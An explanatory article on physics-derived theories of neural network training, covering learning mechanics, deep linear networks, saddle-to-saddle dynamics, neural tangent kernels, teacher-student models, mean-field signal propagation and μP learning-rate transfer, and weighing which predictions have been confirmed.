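# Physics-derived theories of neural network training and the predictions they have confirmed

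## What these theories claim and how a prediction is tested

Physics-derived theories of neural network training use methods from mechanics and statistical physics to describe mathematically how a neural network changes as it learns from data. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. A small experimental network may have a few hundred weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. The theories try to predict measurable features of training, such as how fast the error falls or which settings will still work when the network is ten times larger.

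### Training in brief

Training usually begins with random weights and a collection of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(xᵢ) for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the right answer, and ℓ for the penalty on the gap between them. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient again and repeats:

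θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ(now))

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if η is too small, but if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can increase rapidly.

Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample of examples, called a batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Its width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Learning rate, batch size, width and depth are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts, mostly by trial and error. They want a low test loss, which is the loss on examples not used in training.

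### Why physicists took an interest

To a physicist, the update rule above looks like an equation of motion, but one that programmers wrote and nobody had to infer from observation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) base much of their optimism on this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step, then repeat the training with one setting changed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts this with physical science, where a material object and its mathematical model are different things and may disagree. A neural network is already a mathematical object, so the difficulty lies in understanding it.

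Training is hard to predict because each weight's next step depends on all the other weights through a nested nonlinear function, and the loss also depends on the data, which nobody can describe compactly. A gas presents a similar problem. Newton's laws govern each molecule, and no one can solve them for all the molecules in a balloon, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey the short equation PV = nRT. Physicists derive that law for an infinite number of particles, and it still describes real balloons. Theorists hope that some coarse quantities in training behave as simply.

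Physicists have held this hope for over forty years. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace it to models of memory that used the mathematics of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet. John Hopfield published the best known of these in 1982. Later in the decade, Elizabeth Gardner and others applied the same mathematics to perceptrons, the simplest trainable networks, to study how many patterns one could store. Deep learning then advanced faster than any theory of it. A low point for theory came in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks easily fit labels assigned at random. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so a network's ability to fit its training data could not by itself explain why it does well on new data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, blames that result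 more than any other for the loss of optimism, though it concedes that its title exaggerates. Physics-based work revived at about the same time, with calculations of how signals pass through very wide random networks, and by 2018 several groups had equations for how such networks train. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics recognised the connection between physics and machine learning.

### The learning mechanics programme

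In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors gave this work a common name, learning mechanics, to echo classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. They want a theory that describes training in terms of coarse averages and makes quantitative predictions that an experiment could refute. They cite five bodies of work as evidence that such a theory is emerging.

One approach studies simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, much as physicists study the hydrogen atom. For instance, if a network has no nonlinearities, the equations show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones, an order that also appears in realistic networks. Another approach takes limits, as physicists do with a gas. When the network's width goes to infinity, training becomes either "lazy", meaning the network's internal features barely change, or "rich", meaning they change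 a great deal. Which regime occurs depends on how the initial weights shrink as the width grows.

Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws that experimenters found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. They also cite theories of hyperparameters, which they compare to the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics. An engineer can compute that number from a pipe's diameter and a few properties of the flow, and use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent without solving for the turbulence. Similarly, practitioners can use a set of rules called μP (maximal update parameterization) to carry a learning rate from a small network to a wide one. The last body of work concerns behaviour that very different systems share. For example, two image generators with different architectures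 can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This is probably the loosest of the five bodies of work. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar two networks' internal representations look depends heavily on the measure used.

They concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science".

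### The reception

Some readers thought even this was too generous. In *Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong reviewer who posts as LawrenceC argued that the field mostly explains findings experimenters already had, and that its applications are weak for such a confident title. He made an exception for μP and its relatives, but discounted it because the same rules can be reached by experiment, or with a toy model and some rough algebra. Engineers had told him that such academic theory was no use to them for language models. Imbue, an AI company that supports the programme, describes μP as "now used in production-scale LLM training" in its launch statement for the paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Imbue does not say whose training, and LawrenceC does not name the engineers, so the two claims are hard to weigh against each other.

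A commenter on the review who admired the theory thought its having "so much trouble connecting to the frontier" was informative because the theory was sophisticated. The commenter concluded that the complexity that matters in large language models must lie more in the data than in the learning process. LawrenceC disagreed, asking why anyone should expect a theory of data to do better if theories of learning have been no use in practice.

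Three days after the review, he took back part of it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had remembered μP as one brilliant researcher's invention, but he reported that when he went back to the papers behind it, he found several years of work whose falsifiable predictions had been confirmed in practice. He still doubted the larger claim. In his view, it remained "far from established" why trained networks do well on new data, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn.

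Simon and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about language models. They expect a theory of such systems to take considerable time, but reply that "local theories" of small parts of them are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data, and some newer optimizers. The reply is fair, but the list mixes theoretical and empirical results. Researchers derived the hyperparameter rules by calculation but found scaling laws by measurement, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet reliably derive the scaling exponents in realistic settings.

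### Regularity, derivation and analogy

A measured regularity is a pattern that keeps turning up in experiments. It can be very useful without an explanation. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and Boyle's law of gases also came before the theory behind it. But it is hard to know how far to trust a regularity because, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), an accurate prediction may reflect a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the data. Nguyen thinks most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them, whereas gravity both makes stones fall and holds the Moon in its orbit.

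A derivation starts from the update rule and some stated assumptions and arrives at a quantity. It is useful even when the regularity is already known, because the assumptions indicate where the result should fail. A regularity can also be observed first and derived later. In 2021 experimenters reported that the steepest curvature of the loss tends to climb during training and then level off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Researchers have since derived much of why it stays there, but not why it climbs.

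Analogies translate terms from one field into another. Huang and Deng list such translations for neural network training, in which the loss corresponds to energy, the weights to the interacting parts of a magnet, the noise in SGD to temperature, and a broad flat region of low loss to a state of high entropy. They caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, because it depends on the data and can shift as the training procedure changes. These correspondences can help researchers choose what to calculate, but calling the noise a temperature yields no prediction until someone writes a formula for that temperature and works out what should happen when it doubles.

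A pattern fitted to data can easily be mistaken for a prediction derived from theory. Suppose, as an invented example, that networks of width 100, 200, 400 and 800 take 900, 640, 450 and 320 steps to halve their loss. Ilse has seen all four figures. She fits a curve of the form a/(width)ᵇ to them, finds that a = 9,000 and b = 0.5 fit well, and says her theory of training "predicts a power law". Tomas has seen only the first figure, but he has calculated from the update rule that b must equal one half, so he predicts 225 steps for width 1,600 before anyone trains that network. If it takes 230, his theory has passed a test it could have failed. If it takes 380, the result counts against his theory, whereas Ilse can simply adjust b. Her curve is still useful, since she could also extend it to width 1,600 beforehand and honestly forecast 225 steps. But a success would confirm the pattern without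 supporting her theory of training.

### Five questions for any theory

1. What number or curve did it predict?
2. How much did its authors fit to the data they were predicting?
3. Did anyone test it on networks outside its assumptions?
4. Did it beat a simpler rule with no physics in it?
5. At what scale does it hold, and where does it fail?

Requiring a numerical prediction excludes vague claims such as "larger models do better," which is true but consistent with almost any theory. It also keeps expectations realistic, because the predicted numbers describe averages over many weights and examples. As LawrenceC points out, learning mechanics is not an attempt to recover the particular algorithm inside a particular network.

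Fitting constants to the data is legitimate, but it has to count against the result. With four measurements, Tomas fitted one constant and Ilse fitted two. A quantity that someone measures separately and then puts into the formula does not count against the result in the same way, much as an astronomer may measure the Sun's mass before computing an orbit.

When a prediction matches results in a setting that satisfies the theory's assumptions, the match mostly shows that the algebra is right. Simon and colleagues give the example of replacing a network with a version that is linear in its weights. Theory can accurately predict that version's test error, but the same approach often greatly overstates how many examples ordinary networks need, because they can learn new features, which the linear version cannot do.

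LawrenceC's complaint about μP concerns the comparison with a simpler rule. The simpler rule might be a power law that someone fitted without a theory, or an engineer's rule of thumb. If a few small experiments or half a page of algebra give the same recipe, the recipe's success is weaker evidence for the more elaborate theory behind it.

Scale matters because many of these results hold exactly only at infinite size. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Nobody has yet made this hypothesis precise or proved it, but they say that a general benefit of finite size that couldn't be obtained any other way would refute it. Without a proof, each theory needs its own check. Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant across widths once the networks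 are wide enough, and Imbue suggests that infinite-width approximations become meaningful at widths of around 10,000. Experimenters have to measure how wide a network must be, because the infinite-width limit alone doesn't determine it.

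## Networks whose training can be solved exactly

An exact solution is a formula that gives the state of a network at any moment of training without running the training. No such formula is known for ordinary networks, so theorists solve simplified models. Deep linear networks have no nonlinear units, linearised networks cannot change their features, and teacher–student models do not use real data.

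### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices, the output is y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same output, but using two changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the resulting equations for learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

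The analysis begins with the correlations between inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs might be living things and the outputs their properties, such as having wings or roots. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits the table of correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength s. Here the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

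The solution needs two assumptions. The inputs must be "whitened", so that no input feature correlates with another and all have the same variance. The initial weights must also line up with the modes, which gives each mode a private channel through the hidden layer. The modes then never interact, and two numbers describe each one: its weight a in the first layer and its weight b in the second. For very small steps, gradient descent becomes

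τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ = 1/η sets the unit of time. The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and the product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Training keeps a² − b² constant (one of the conserved quantities that a later section covers), so weights that start equal stay equal. In that case a² + b² is simply 2u:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

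Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until its food runs out. Growth is slow at first because there is little of u to grow from, it is fastest halfway, and it stops at s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Setting u = s/2 gives the time at which a mode is half learned, (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). If the initial strength u₀ is 0.001, a mode with s = 2 is half learned at about 1.9τ and a mode with s = 1 at about 3.5τ, or roughly 1,900 and 3,450 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final strength.

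Smaller initial weights make the steps in the loss curve more distinct, because they lengthen the wait before each mode climbs without slowing the climb. If u₀ is one millionth, the half-way times move to 3.6τ and 6.9τ, but each mode still takes as long as before to climb from 10% to 90% (about 1.1τ for the strong one and 2.2τ for the weak one).

Saxe and colleagues tested the curve on an artificial dataset of 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching tree. The curve had no free parameters to fit, since s comes from the data and u₀ from the initial weights. They trained a linear network from small random weights, which breaks the assumption about alignment, and also a network with tanh units, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity. Both networks followed the formula fairly well, with some delay because the modes competed. Saxe and colleagues warned that the tanh result was "likely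 to be problem dependent".

They also made a riskier prediction, that the number of training steps levels off as a network gets deeper, provided the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. This follows from an equation that the same method gives for any number of layers. To test it, they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, trying twenty learning rates at each depth. The number of training steps levelled off and the best learning rate shrank as predicted.

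This works only if the modes start out strong enough. The usual random initial weights preserve the size of a signal on average, but over many layers they amplify a few directions and nearly erase the rest. Training time grew with depth when networks started from these weights, but not when they started from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The theory therefore led to a better initialization than the engineers' rule of thumb, at least for linear networks, although the gain was modest at around six layers, a common depth at the time.

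According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also reproduce several psychological findings about how infants acquire concepts, including that they learn broad categories before narrow ones. This match is qualitative, so it should count for less than the depth experiment.

### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus have a geometric explanation. When every weight is zero, the gradient is zero too, but the loss is not at a minimum. The network is at a saddle point, like a hiker at the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but falls away in some directions. A network with tiny weights starts near this saddle and leaves it slowly. Once it has learned the strongest mode it comes close to another saddle, because that mode no longer produces any error and the weights for the other modes are still tiny. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. (Whether such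 steps deserve the name "phase transition" is a separate question, for a later section.)

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this account beyond linear networks. They proved that for every point of zero gradient in a narrow network, any wider network of the same design has a zero-gradient point at which it computes the same function. During training, a wide network can therefore pass through the best one-unit solution, then the best two-unit solution, and so on. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) or an attention head (a part of a language model that selects which earlier words to draw on).

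The waiting has two different causes. In a linear network, strong modes grow faster than weak ones, so the data determine the order in which modes are learned. In linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in language models, each head's relative growth rate rises with its size, so the initial weights matter more. A simple model of this growth is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head. If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the second has reached only 0.004 when the first reaches 1. The first head's lead has grown from 25% to a factor of about 250, whereas under exponential growth at a shared rate it would have stayed at 25%.

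These causes lead to opposite predictions. If all the modes have equal strength, a linear network should lose every plateau except the first, while linear attention should keep its plateaus. Adding units should not change how a linear network trains, but it should speed up linear attention, because the leading heads start closer together when there are many random heads. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in simulation. They also predicted and then observed a training curve that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen before, in which a network that starts with large weights built from only a few modes improves quickly at first and reaches its plateaus afterwards. However, the simulations were small, with three modes and typically 25 attention heads, and the analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic.

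The architecture can change the number of steps. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. An attention head normally has separate "key" and "query" weights, which together determine what it attends to. Models with separate key and query matrices improved at the task in a series of steps, while models that had them merged into one matrix, as theorists often do for convenience, acquired the ability in one abrupt drop of the loss.

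Work on fuller versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, has mostly described the early stages of training. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026) and *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), the key and query weights stay near their small initial size while other weights grow, and begin to matter only later. *Focus and Dilution* attributes this delay to the gradient for the keys and queries, which has no linear term at the start of training. Other work covers deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that a single direction dominates the best route away from the first saddle in the deeper layers. By layer 16, that direction is at least twice as strong as any other.

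None of this gives the length of a plateau in a deep nonlinear network. Curvature is not much help, because in deeper networks, as Huang and Deng point out, a saddle may have no direction of negative curvature at all. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived how the length of the first plateau scales for networks with smooth nonlinearities. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the waiting time

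- stays constant if r = 1,
- grows like log(1/ε) if r = 2,
- grows like 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more.

With four small layers, halving ε makes the wait about four times as long, whether the network has five layers or fifty in total. The wait is also inversely proportional to Γ. Γ is the length of the vector whose entries are the average products of the target with each input feature, so it can be computed from the training set.

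The law does not fix the value of one constant for each r. Rawal and DeWeese set it with a single measurement on MNIST images, then predicted the waits for other values of ε, for other targets, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The measured times were close to the predictions. In a separate test, they compared Γ with a cruder measure of the signal, which adds up the strengths of the target's components without regard to whether they cancel. They set the constant from 17 conditions and predicted one held out. Predictions from Γ were off by 0.81% on average, and those from the cruder measure were off by 49%.

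This is the best quantitative result in the saddle-to-saddle literature covered here, and it relies on very little fitting. But it covers only the first escape from a saddle, in networks with a single output number. In that setting, all the components of the target start to emerge together, so the staircase pattern of learning hasn't begun.

### Linearised networks

The other way to linearise keeps the nonlinear units but treats the output as a linear function of the weights. It replaces the network f by a first-order approximation around its initial weights θ₀:

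f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is accurate as long as the weights barely move, as in the lazy regime. One fixed function then governs training, the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on one example affects the output on another. If the network's output on x is too high by e, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes its output on x′ by −η e K(x, x′), where η is the learning rate. So if K is large for two photographs of cats, a correction on one carries over to the other. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. If K stays fixed, training reduces to kernel regression, an older statistical method whose solution has a known formula.

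That makes it possible to calculate the test error. Any kernel, together with a distribution of inputs, has a set of basic patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue μᵢ that measures how readily the kernel learns it. Canatar and colleagues derived the error for a general kernel in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), and a 2023 paper led by James Simon put the result in a compact form. With n training examples, no noise and no regularisation, the network learns a fraction Lᵢ of pattern i:

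Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that Σ Lᵢ = n

test error = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

Here vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the target function. The rule Σ Lᵢ = n means that n examples provide a total of n units of learning, divided among the patterns, with the largest shares going to those with large eigenvalues.

In an invented example, a kernel has ten strong patterns with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. With 19 training examples, κ is about 0.1, so the network learns 91% of each strong pattern and 1% of each weak one. The test error is about 1.5% of the target's mean square if the target consists of strong patterns, and about 175% if it consists of weak ones, which is worse than the 100% error of a network that always answers zero.

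Simon and colleagues show the agreement with measured test errors in a plot rather than as a percentage. The formula has no constants fitted to the measured errors. It does require the vᵢ, which for real data must be estimated from a large labelled sample, so the theory is probably more useful for explaining a learning curve than for forecasting one for a new task.

The budget also explains why linearised networks need so much data. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions and are spread evenly over a sphere, and the target is a cubic function of one direction. The kernel of an ordinary fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it gives the same eigenvalue to all of the roughly 171,600 cubic patterns. With 10,000 examples, it can learn at most 10,000/171,600 of the target, or about 6%. A network that can change its features can learn to use only the direction that matters. Theorists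 have proved for several targets of this sort that such networks need fewer examples than any kernel method.

Linearised networks may still describe one current practice, fine-tuning, in which a trained language model is trained further on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens close to the linearised regime, which is plausible because the model has already learned its features and its weights need to change only a little.

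### Teachers and students

In a teacher–student model, one network with fixed weights (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) trains on those labels, so the experimenter knows exactly what the student has to learn. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla derived the equations that describe training for two-layer networks when the student sees each example only once.

Let the inputs have N dimensions, each an independent Gaussian random number, and let the student's hidden neurons have weight vectors wᵢ and the teacher's w*ₘ. A neuron responds only to the projection of the input onto its weight vector. For Gaussian inputs these projections are themselves Gaussian, and their joint distribution depends only on the overlaps between the vectors:

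Rᵢₘ = wᵢ · w*ₘ / N,  Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ / N

R measures how closely each student neuron resembles each teacher neuron, and Q measures the sizes and similarities of the student's own neurons. The average error depends on the student's weights only through R and Q. If N is a million and both networks have two hidden neurons, the student has two million first-layer weights but only seven overlaps, four in R and three in Q.

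The overlaps also obey equations of their own. Each example nudges them by an amount of order 1/N, and over many examples the random parts of the nudges average out. As N goes to infinity, with α = (examples seen)/N as the measure of time,

dRᵢₘ/dα = η⟨δᵢ νₘ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢ λₖ + δₖ λᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢ δₖ⟩

where λᵢ and νₘ are the student's and teacher's projections, δᵢ is the error signal that reaches neuron i, and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs.

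In the simplest case each network is a single linear neuron, and the equations collapse into one for the error E:

dE/dα = −η(2 − η)E

The error therefore falls exponentially. It falls fastest at η = 1, and training fails to converge once η reaches 2. With η = 1 and 1,000 input dimensions, 3,000 examples cut the error to about 5% of its initial value. The η² term sets the upper limit on the learning rate. Gradient flow lacks this term because it assumes infinitely small steps.

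With several nonlinear neurons, the equations produce a plateau in the error. At first, every student neuron learns the same average of the teacher's neurons. The error falls again as small initial differences between the student neurons grow and each specialises in one teacher neuron.

In 2019 Sebastian Goldt and colleagues proved that these equations become exact for large inputs, then used them to study students with more neurons than their teachers. When they trained only the first layer, larger students had higher test error. When they trained both layers, the error stayed level or fell as the student grew. Even in one of the simplest models available, whether larger networks generalise better depends on which layers are trained.

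Simon and colleagues list several exact results from 2025 that give the training dynamics and scaling laws of networks whose neurons square their input. They say that each of these nonlinear models describes only part of learning, and that no framework yet unites them.

These models assume that inputs are independent Gaussian numbers labelled by a teacher network, and real images and text fit neither assumption. The escape law of Rawal and DeWeese suggests that this mismatch matters less for some quantities than for others. They first derived the law for a teacher–student model, then showed that it requires only Γ and some mild conditions on the data, which let them test it on photographs with ordinary class labels. The first escape depends on a simple average over the data, while later stages of learning presumably depend on much more.

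### What carries over to other networks

A match inside a solvable model mostly confirms the algebra, so breaking one assumption at a time gives more useful evidence. Saxe and colleagues did this with random initial weights and still found the S-curve. They went a step further with a tanh network, but that result is weaker than it looks because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. A tanh network with small weights is therefore nearly linear early in training, and they expected their solution to lose accuracy after that. Zhang and colleagues have since explained that a tanh network does start by growing along one direction, but nothing then guides it to the next saddle, so in general it probably has no staircase.

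Extrapolating from one solvable model to another architecture can also give the wrong answer. Extra width speeds up training in linear attention but not in deep linear networks. The general picture of saddles and plateaus holds for both, but only a new calculation could show that the effect of width differs.

Solvable models are more reliable as constraints on other theories because, as Simon and colleagues observe, any complete theory of deep learning must reproduce these cases. A proposed law of training that gives the wrong learning order for a two-layer linear network is wrong, even if it fits a few large models well.

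The failures of exactly solvable networks can also be informative. A linearised network can share its architecture and initial weights with an ordinary one, so comparing how much data each needs isolates the effect of changing features. Researchers needed a different infinite-width limit to explain how features can still change in very wide networks.

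## Wide-network limits and hyperparameter transfer

The earliest infinite-width calculations covered untrained networks with random weights, but they gave a testable prediction about which deep networks could be trained. Later calculations covered training itself and led to the μP rules for transferring learning rates.

### Signals in a random network

Suppose the weights into each layer are random, with variance σ_w²/n for a layer with n inputs, and the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) have variance σ_b². Each neuron adds up many small random terms, so in a wide layer its input follows a Gaussian distribution. The variance q of that distribution then describes the whole layer, and a recursion carries it from layer l to the next:

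q(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(l) z)²] + σ_b²

Here φ is the neuron's nonlinearity, z is a standard Gaussian random variable, and E is the average over z. Physicists call this a mean-field theory because each neuron responds only to the average behaviour of the layer below. Ben Poole and colleagues developed it for deep networks in 2016. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that q quickly settles at a fixed value q*, generally with no sign of a phase transition.

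The transition appears when two different inputs pass through the same network. If σ_w is small, their signals become more alike at each layer, until the network can no longer tell the inputs apart. If σ_w is large, even two nearly identical inputs end up with quite different signals. Theorists call these the ordered and chaotic phases, and the boundary between them lies where

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

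equals 1. With tanh units and no biases, this happens at σ_w = 1. The same χ is the factor by which the mean squared gradient changes per layer as it travels back from the output. Over a hundred layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, and χ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 14,000.

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used this to predict how deep a network can be and still train. The correlation between two signals approaches its final value as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the layer number and, in the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ. The chaotic phase has a similar formula. Far beyond ξ layers, the signal retains almost no information about which input produced it. ξ is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, about 100 layers at χ = 0.99, and infinite at the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1. They found that networks could be trained only if their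 depth was not much larger than ξ.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018). They trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST digits with many values of σ_w and plotted the measured accuracy. The predicted depth limit, drawn at 6ξ, closely followed the edge of the trainable region. The factor of six doesn't come from the theory, however, so the test is stronger evidence for how the limit varies with σ_w than for its exact value.

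The more striking test used extremely deep networks. At the time, networks with hundreds of layers could be trained only with additions such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, or batch normalization, which rescales signals during training. The theory implied that well-chosen random weights should be enough. Starting on the boundary proved necessary but not sufficient, because very deep networks, like Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, trained quickly only with orthogonal weights. A 4,000-layer network that started from Gaussian weights on the boundary was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 steps, while one that started from orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

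The calculation also showed that random filters blur spatial detail over many layers unless each filter starts with all its weight at its centre. With this correction added, plain tanh networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10 photographs. A 2,048-layer network without it reached about 70% on CIFAR-10.

This is a clear success for a theory of random networks, but it concerns whether a network can train and is little guide to how well it performs once trained. Accuracy on new images stopped improving with depth somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues inferred that residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make deep networks trainable.

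### Lazy and rich limits

What happens during training depends on how the network's output shrinks with width. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/nᵖ) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where the aᵢ are of order one, and suppose training has to change the output by about 1. If p = 1/2, each neuron needs to change its response by only about 1/√n, because n small changes in a useful direction add up to n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. That is about 1% at width 10,000 and nothing at infinite width. The features stay fixed while the output changes, which is the lazy regime that the NTK describes. If p = 1, every neuron has to change by about 1 however wide the network is, so the features must change too. This is the rich regime. At infinite width such a network outputs zero before training, because its random contributions cancel, but the output becomes nonzero once training begins.

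The same choice matters in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a student network of 200 neurons learned from a teacher network of three, with the student's output multiplied by α/n. With α = 0.1, the student's neurons grew and turned towards the teacher's directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues compare this to a material that deforms elastically under a small force and permanently under a large one. Huang and Deng caution that whether a sharp transition separates the two regimes depends on the model.

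The NTK gives a simple theory of the lazy limit, but the rich limit needs equations for features that keep changing. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan used dynamical mean-field theory to derive such equations for deep networks in 2022. In an infinitely wide layer, a neuron is affected by the others only through averages. One set of averages records how similar the layer's activity on example x at time t is to its activity on example x′ at time t′, and another set does the same for gradients. Given these averages, one can calculate the random history of a typical neuron. Averaging over many such histories must reproduce the same averages, so the solver starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the two agree. In the lazy limit, the averages stay constant during training and the equations reduce to the NTK theory.

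Solving these equations takes a lot of computation. With 100 examples and 100 training steps, each layer needs a 10,000 by 10,000 table of similarities. The method is probably better suited to explaining small experiments than to forecasting large ones.

### Deriving μP

μP comes from a demand that sounds almost trivial: at each training step, every layer's output should change by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's width. Consider the input to one hidden neuron, h = Σ Wⱼxⱼ, a sum over n neurons in the layer below. The initial weights have nothing to do with the inputs, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows like √n. Giving the weights variance 1/n keeps h at order one.

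The updates add up differently because the gradient for Wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ. The changes ΔWⱼxⱼ therefore tend to share a sign, and their sum grows like n. People usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly η per step. The change in h is then about ηn, which stays constant as n grows only if η is proportional to 1/n.

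Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 works best for the hidden layers at width 256. At width 4,096 the rule gives

0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

If the inputs have size one and every term has the same sign, a step changes h by 2.56 at both widths. If the rate stayed at 0.01, the wider network's h would change by about 41.

Other parts of the network need different rules. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each word and doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate stays the same as the width n grows. The output layer's learning rate shrinks as 1/n, and its initial weights have variance 1/n², which puts the network in the rich regime. Attention scores are sums over the d entries of a key and a query, and μP divides them by d instead of the usual √d because keys and queries become correlated during training.

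Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the general theory in 2021. As Simon and colleagues summarise it, every way of scaling with width leads to either the lazy or the rich limit, unless it makes training diverge or leaves the network's outputs unchanged. μP gives the rich limit, with every layer learning. The derivation assumes that updates stay fully aligned with the inputs and that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity.

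### The transfer experiments

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, tested whether μP lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a larger one. If μP keeps the size of each layer's changes constant as width grows, the best learning rate should also stay constant, apart from the prescribed factors of width. In simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard setup but did not shift under μP.

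They then tested 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. Its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 using well-tuned published settings, and the whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

In the paper's largest test, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was shrunk from width 4,096 to width 256, leaving about 40 million parameters. Tuning the small model took 7% as much compute as training the large one. The large model then reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter model on the paper's suite of tests. However, the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model was trained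 at higher numerical precision after repeated divergences. The transferred settings were good, but these differences make it unclear how much of the improvement came from μP.

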